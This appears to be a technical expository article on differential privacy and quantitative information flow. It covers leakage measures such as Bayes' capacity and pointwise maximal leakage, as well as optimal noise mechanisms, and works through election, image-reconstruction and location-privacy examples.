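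The experiments used two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). Each has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, which Biswas and colleagues reduced to 16 × 16 pixels. They trained a network with 13,700 parameters for three passes over the data, in batches of 128 images. They then ran an existing reconstruction attack for 10,000 iterations and measured the mean squared error between the original and reconstructed images, where a larger error means better protection.

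| Noise | ε | Error, MNIST | Error, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.49 | 3.92 | 2.50 |
| Gaussian | 173 | 2.82 | 1.83 |
| Von Mises–Fisher | 0.49 | 4.40 | 2.95 |
| Von Mises–Fisher | 173 | 4.31 | 2.88 |

On both datasets, von Mises–Fisher noise at ε = 173 protected the images better than Gaussian noise at ε = 0.49, so ε is a poor way to compare different kinds of noise. When Biswas and colleagues plotted the errors against Bayes' capacity instead, lower capacity corresponded to larger errors for both kinds of noise, and similar capacities corresponded to similar errors.

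The extra protection reduced accuracy. At ε = 0.49, the network classified 86.6% of MNIST test images correctly when trained with Gaussian noise, 33.0% with von Mises–Fisher noise and 94.0% without noise. On Fashion-MNIST the figures were 74.9%, 45.0% and 84.7%.

Biswas and colleagues report that von Mises–Fisher noise still protects better than Gaussian noise when the two give equal accuracy, but their tables support this only modestly. The accuracies are closest for batches of 16 images. On MNIST, von Mises–Fisher noise gives 67% accuracy and an error of 4.04, compared with 68% and 3.85 for Gaussian noise, so von Mises–Fisher noise protects better. On Fashion-MNIST, von Mises–Fisher noise gives 56% and 2.76, compared with 57% and 2.80 for Gaussian noise, so Gaussian noise protects slightly better. The evidence for Bayes' capacity also comes from one small network and one attack. Biswas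 and colleagues recommend using it alongside ε, since neither number covers every kind of attack.

### Leakage from a single answer

Bayes' capacity remains an average over outputs. Pointwise maximal leakage, which Saeidian and colleagues developed, instead measures each output z separately, as the logarithm of

max over x of p(x|z) / p(x).

This ratio is the largest factor by which seeing z can raise the probability of any secret, or an attacker's expected gain under any non-negative gain function.

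In the example of the rare warning, an attacker who gave the first database probability 1/2 becomes certain of it when he sees the warning, so the warning leaks 1 bit. If he had given it probability 1/1,000, the leakage would be about 10 bits, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. For any mechanism, the largest leakage over all outputs and priors is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two entries in the same column.

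Differential privacy limits this ratio for a table that describes one person's value, with the other entries fixed. The largest natural logarithm of the ratio, over all people and all choices of the other entries, is the smallest ε that the mechanism satisfies. The converse that fails for average leakage therefore holds for leakage at the worst output and the worst prior. Taking the worst output alone is not enough, because in the symmetric example from 2010 every output leaks only about 0.0145 bits if the prior is uniform.

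One can also calculate pointwise leakage for the prior that actually describes the data. Saeidian and colleagues show that leakage under Laplace noise can then be well below ε if the data are hard to predict. The calculation also includes correlations. For the ten people who share a value, the most revealing counts raise the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.73.

Two 2026 papers continued research on the measure. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* motivates it by noting that averages can severely underestimate the risk from rare but revealing outputs. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* treats it as a generalization of local differential privacy, in which people add noise to their own data before sharing it, as in the yes/no survey.

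A guarantee that limits the leakage of most outputs but ignores a few rare ones can fail when the outputs are processed further. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) gives an example in which the original mechanism leaks at most log(10/9), except with probability 0.1. After processing, both possible outputs leak log(6/5), which is more.

For example, suppose a mechanism with the same numbers reports on a yes/no secret with a uniform prior. One time in ten, it reveals the secret and announces that it has done so. Otherwise, it gives a hint that is correct with probability 5/9. If someone removes the announcement, every report is correct with probability 0.9 × 5/9 + 0.1 = 0.6. The rare disclosure, which the guarantee didn't cover, now makes every report more informative than the guarantee allowed.

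Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, address a different problem with single outputs. Leakage is usually measured by subtracting the attacker's uncertainty after an output from the uncertainty before it, and the result can be negative. In one example, the secret is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. An output that rules out 00 raises the Shannon entropy from about 0.67 bits to 1 bit, so the leakage is about −0.33 bits, even though the attacker has learned that the first digit is 1.

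They trace the error to using the same probability distribution to choose the attacker's guess and to judge it. Their definition separates these roles. Given what is known after the output, the old guess of 00 has no chance of being right and the new guess has an even chance, so the output has helped the attacker. The new measure agrees with the usual one when averaged over all outputs.

Soares and colleagues also show that extra noise can help an attacker in a particular run, even though it cannot help on average. Suppose the true answer is "no", a first round of noise changes it to "yes", and a second round changes it back. An attacker who sees the result of the first round guesses wrong, while one who sees only the result of the second guesses right.

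## The most useful mechanism for a given level of privacy

Once a curator has set ε, the natural choice is the most useful mechanism that satisfies ε-differential privacy. Alvim and colleagues look for it among oblivious mechanisms, whose noise depends only on the true answer to the query. The query f maps the database x to a true answer y, and a noise channel H then maps y to the reported answer z. Leakage is about how x relates to z, while utility is about how y relates to z and so depends only on H.

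A user who receives z makes a guess y′ about the true answer, and a gain function gives the value of guessing y′ when y is true. Utility is the expected gain of a user who guesses as well as possible. Alvim and colleagues use the identity gain function (called "binary" in 2011), which gives 1 for the exact answer and 0 for anything else. The best guess is then the y that makes p(y) · p(z|y) largest, so

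utility = Σ over z of max over y of p(y) · p(z|y).

This is the posterior vulnerability of the true answer. An honest user trying to recover the answer is in the same position as an attacker trying to guess the database.

A user's best guess of the true count often differs from the reported count. Ghosh, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008), in *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms*, studied the geometric mechanism, which adds a random whole number to a count. Each step away from zero divides the number's probability by e^ε. Suppose five people vote, ε = ln 2, and a user knows that the vote was unanimous but considers 0 and 5 equally likely. The reported count is correct only a third of the time. But if the user guesses 5 after any report of 3 or more, and 0 otherwise, the guess is wrong only one time in twelve.

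### The bound and the mechanism that attains it

Differential privacy compares adjacent databases, but H takes answers as input, so Alvim and colleagues call two answers adjacent if some pair of adjacent databases produces them. The whole mechanism is ε-differentially private exactly when, for any two adjacent answers, the probabilities that H gives the same report differ by at most a factor of e^ε.

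The query determines the shape of the resulting graph. One person can change a count by at most one, so the possible counts form a line. If the query is which city gave a candidate the most votes, one ballot can change the answer from any city to any other when the vote is close, so every pair of answers is adjacent and the graph is a clique.

Let n_d be the number of answers at distance d from a given answer. If the graph is distance-regular or vertex-transitive, n_d is the same wherever one starts. If the true answers are also equally likely, then

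utility ≤ 1 / Σ over d of n_d · e^(−εd).

The proof is the one that bounded leakage about a whole database, applied to the graph of answers. A mechanism attains the bound if it makes every inequality in that proof an equality:

p(z|y) = e^(−ε·d(y,z)) / Σ over d of n_d · e^(−εd).

The true answer is the likeliest report, and the probability falls by a factor of e^ε with each step away from it.

This is a case of the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Kunal Talwar designed for queries whose answers need not be numbers. It gives every possible output a score and reports each output with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Here the score is −ε times the output's distance from the true answer. In general, moving to an adjacent true answer can change both the exponential and the total that divides it by a factor of up to e^ε each, so the guarantee is only 2ε. In a symmetric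 graph the total is the same for every true answer, so the guarantee is ε.

In the second conference paper of 2011, Alvim and colleagues wrote that the formula gives a legal, ε-differentially private channel for any graph. A line of six answers with ε = ln 2 is a counterexample. The exponentials add up to about 1.97 for an answer at the end of the line and 2.63 for one near the middle, so no single constant makes both rows add up to 1. Dividing each row by its own total gives a legal channel, but not an ε-differentially private one. It reports 0 with probability 0.508 if the true answer is 0 and 0.205 if it is 1. The ratio is 2.48, and the guarantee allows at most 2. The 2015 article requires symmetry.

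The 2015 paper also corrects the first 2011 paper, in which Alvim and colleagues stated a bound on utility for all priors. No such bound can hold, because a user who is already 90% sure of the answer has a utility of at least 0.9. The 2015 theorem assumes that the true answers are uniformly distributed.

### Two questions about an election

Alvim and colleagues try the mechanism on an election with ε = ln 2. The first query is for the city, among six labelled A to F, that gave a certain candidate the most votes. Each city has five others at distance 1, so the bound is 1/(1 + 5/2) = 2/7, or about 0.286. The optimal mechanism outputs the right city with probability 2/7 and each wrong one with probability 1/7. A guess without the report would be right one time in six.

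For comparison, they number the cities from 0 to 5 and apply the geometric mechanism as if the numbers were counts. A and F are adjacent answers, so the five steps between them can together change a probability by a factor of at most 2, or about 1.15 per step. The noise must therefore be wide, and it often produces a number below 0 or above 5, which the mechanism replaces with the city at that end. It reports A or F at least three-quarters of the time, whichever city is correct, and its utility is only 0.224.

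The second query counts how many of five voters chose the candidate. The possible counts, 0 to 5, form a line, which is not symmetric because 0 has one neighbour and 1 has two. Alvim and colleagues make it symmetric by treating 0 and 5 as adjacent, which turns the line into a ring. The extra adjacency only adds a constraint, so the resulting mechanism is still private. In the ring, the numbers of answers at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 from any given answer are 1, 2, 2 and 1, which gives a utility of 8/21, or about 0.381.

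The geometric mechanism does better here, with a utility of 4/9 (about 0.444) in its truncated form, which reports 0 for any result below 0 and 5 for any result above 5. It benefits because it doesn't have to make 0 and 5 hard to tell apart. A report of 5 is 32 times as likely when everyone voted for the candidate as when nobody did.

The first 2011 paper gave the ring mechanism a utility of 4/11, about 0.364. Its construction needed the same number of answers at every distance above zero, but a ring of six has only one answer at distance 3. The authors doubled that answer's probability to compensate, which left less for the true answer. The 2015 formula allows the number of answers to vary with distance.

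The shape of the graph matters even more when there are many possible answers. With 100 cities, the best mechanism for the first query is right about 2% of the time. With 99 voters, which give 100 possible counts, the truncated geometric mechanism is still right slightly more than a third of the time.

### Usefulness and leakage

If the n possible true answers are equally likely, the most useful oblivious mechanism is also the one that can leak most about the database. This follows from the definitions by a short calculation. With p(y) = 1/n, utility is 1/n times the sum of the column maxima of H. The table for the whole mechanism has a row for every database, but each row is a copy of the row of H for that database's true answer. The column maxima are therefore the same, and

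min-capacity = log2(n × utility).

| Query | Mechanism | Utility | Min-capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with most votes | Adapted geometric | 0.224 | 0.43 bits |
| City with most votes | Exponential | 0.286 | 0.78 bits |
| Number of votes | Exponential, on a ring | 0.381 | 1.19 bits |
| Number of votes | Truncated geometric | 0.444 | 1.42 bits |

A mechanism can leak more about the database without leaking more about any one person, which ε limits separately. Suppose an attacker knows how four of the five people voted and thinks the fifth is equally likely to have voted for or against the candidate. Under both mechanisms, every reported count is exactly twice as likely under one of the two possible true counts as under the other. The attacker therefore guesses the fifth vote correctly with probability 2/3, a leakage of 0.415 bits, which is the one-person bound for a yes/no fact. The truncated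 geometric mechanism is more useful than the ring mechanism and leaks more about the election, but it leaks no more about this voter. With 1,000 voters, the truncated geometric mechanism has a min-capacity of about 8.4 bits, and the leakage about one voter is still 0.415 bits.

### Users who already know something

Users seldom consider all answers equally likely. Suppose a user gives city A a probability of 1/2 and each of the other five cities 1/10. Even after a report of "B", A is 2.5 times as likely as B, so the user guesses A whatever the report is and is right half the time, the same as without the report. No other mechanism with ε = ln 2 would help either, because a single report can change the odds between two adjacent answers by a factor of at most 2.

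The exponential mechanism may not be the most useful one when the user's knowledge is less one-sided. If a user knows that the winner was A or F, with even odds, it lets them guess correctly 57% of the time. The adapted geometric mechanism, which was worse under a uniform prior, lets them guess correctly 65% of the time. A mechanism designed for this user would report only A or F and raise the figure to 67%.

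Alvim and colleagues test one non-uniform prior, with probability 1/10 for each of A and F and 1/5 for each of the other four cities. Their mechanism again has a utility of 0.286, against about 0.241 for the geometric one. A mechanism that never reports A or F has a higher utility and satisfies the same privacy guarantee. If one of the other four cities is right, it names that city with probability 2/5 and each of the remaining three with probability 1/5. If A or F is right, it picks one of the four at random. Its utility is 0.8 × 2/5 = 0.32.

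### One mechanism for every user

Ghosh and colleagues proved that the geometric mechanism is optimal for counts whatever a user's prior, provided that each user interprets the reports in the way that suits them best. A curator therefore doesn't need to know what users believe. The theorem holds whether a user wants an exact guess or has any other loss function that never decreases as the guess moves away from the true count, such as the size of the error or its square.

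The proof finds one user's best mechanism with a linear program that minimizes expected loss subject to the privacy constraints. The constraints are the same for all users, and only the loss differs. Some optimal solution always lies at a corner of the region the constraints allow. Ghosh and colleagues show that every corner that is optimal for some user can be obtained from the geometric mechanism by relabelling its outputs.

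In one of their examples, the count runs from 0 to 5, ε is ln 2, and the loss is the error raised to the power 1.5. The user considers 0, 2, 4 and 5 equally likely and 1 and 3 impossible. The user should read a report of 1 as 2 but still read a report of 3 as 3, even though that count is impossible, because 3 is a safe compromise between 2 and 4.

In practice, this lets the curator publish one noisy count for everybody. Designing a separate answer for each user would require knowing their beliefs and goals, and every additional answer would use up more of the privacy budget. In *Universally Optimal Privacy Mechanisms for Minimax Agents* (2010), Gupte and Sundararajan proved a similar result for cautious users, who minimize their worst-case loss instead of an average.

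Brenner and Nissim (2010), in *Impossibility of Differentially Private Universally Optimal Mechanisms*, showed that such mechanisms exist for essentially no other queries. If the graph of answers is not a line, no single mechanism is optimal for every prior.

An example with three cities, A, B and C, and ε = ln 2 shows the conflict. A user who considers A and B equally likely can guess correctly at most two-thirds of the time, and reaches that limit only if every report is exactly twice as likely under one of the two cities as under the other. The same condition applies to the other two pairs for users torn between B and C or between A and C. But if a report's probabilities differ by a factor of 2 between A and B and again between B and C, they are either equal or differ by a factor of 4 between A and C, so no mechanism can be best for all three users.

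### Mechanisms that are optimal for a range of priors

In *A differentially private mechanism of optimal utility for a region of priors*, ElSalamouny, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2013) ask which users one mechanism can serve equally well, again using the identity gain function. For each answer i, they define a corner prior, which gives every answer j a probability proportional to e^(−ε·d(i,j)). They call a prior ε-regular if it is a weighted average of corner priors.

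In the six-city example, a corner prior gives one city 2/7 and the others 1/7 each, so the regular priors are those that give every city at least 1/7. The prior with 1/10 for A and F is not regular, which is why a better mechanism could exist for it. Under every regular prior, the probabilities of adjacent answers differ by a factor of at most e^ε. This condition is not enough to make a prior regular, because the prior with 1/10 for A and F also meets it.

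ElSalamouny and colleagues derive an upper limit on utility for each regular prior. They then describe a mechanism, called the tight-constraints mechanism, that reaches the limit for all of them at once. It satisfies

p(z|y) = e^(−ε·d(y,z)) · p(z|z)

for every y and z. The probability of a report still falls by e^ε per step, but its peak p(z|z) can differ from one report to another. For the count of five votes with ε = ln 2, the peaks are 2/3 for the reports 0 and 5 and 1/3 for the rest, which gives exactly the truncated geometric mechanism. In a symmetric graph the peaks can all be equal, which gives the mechanism of Alvim and colleagues. That mechanism is therefore optimal for every regular prior as well as the uniform one.

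A tight-constraints mechanism exists only if the uniform prior is regular, and for many queries this rules out the small values of ε that give stronger privacy. ElSalamouny and colleagues tried a sum over 150 people with values from 0 to 5, and a pair of counts over 30 people. The smallest workable ε was 0.8 for the sum and 0.9 for the pair of counts. Their mechanism was clearly more useful than geometric noise under a uniform prior from those values up to 1.3, the highest they tested.

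The same reasoning gives an upper bound on leakage about a database with a regular prior, and this bound is usually lower than the general bound for all priors. In their example, each of five people independently has one of four values, with probabilities 0.3, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.2. At ε = 1, the general bound is 4.6 bits and the bound for this prior is 3.3 bits.

They also apply the new bound at ε = 0.5, after checking numerically that the prior is regular from ε = 0.48 upward. The new bound there is 1.2 bits, compared with 2.5 for the general one. Applying it there appears to be a mistake, because by their definition the prior is regular only if the rarest value has a probability of at least 1/(3 + e^ε), which requires ε ≥ ln 2, or about 0.69. At ε = 0.5, a mechanism that publishes a noisy copy of the database but never reports the rarest value leaks about 1.3 bits, which exceeds the 1.2-bit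 bound.

### Other measures of distance

Brenner and Nissim's result depends on what counts as adjacent. Standard differential privacy protects any change to a person's value equally, so if values run from 0 to 5, one person can move a sum by up to 5 in a single step. Metric privacy can instead allow a ratio of up to e^ε for a change of 1 and e^(5ε) for a change of 5. The possible sums then form a line, and geometric noise is optimal for every prior, as it is for counts, but large changes are less protected. For queries whose answers vary continuously, *The Laplace Mechanism has optimal utility for differential privacy over continuous queries* (2021) proves that Laplace noise, the continuous counterpart of geometric noise, is optimal.

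ElSalamouny, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2014), in *Generalized differential privacy*, extended the theory of regular priors to arbitrary distances and applied it to location privacy. A phone user looking for nearby restaurants can send a noisy position. The privacy guarantee makes close locations hard to tell apart but lets the service distinguish Paris from London. The researchers compared the tight-constraints mechanism with two-dimensional Laplace noise on a grid of 100 × 100 locations, one kilometre apart. With all locations equally likely and ε from 0.4 to 1.3, the tight-constraints mechanism was clearly more useful.

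Building the mechanism requires inverting a matrix with 10,000 rows. This takes far less computation than the large optimization problems of an earlier method, which its designers had tested on only 30 locations. But utility is still the probability of guessing the exact grid point. Someone looking for a restaurant would usually be content with a neighboring point, and the mechanism is not guaranteed to be optimal for gain functions that reward near misses.
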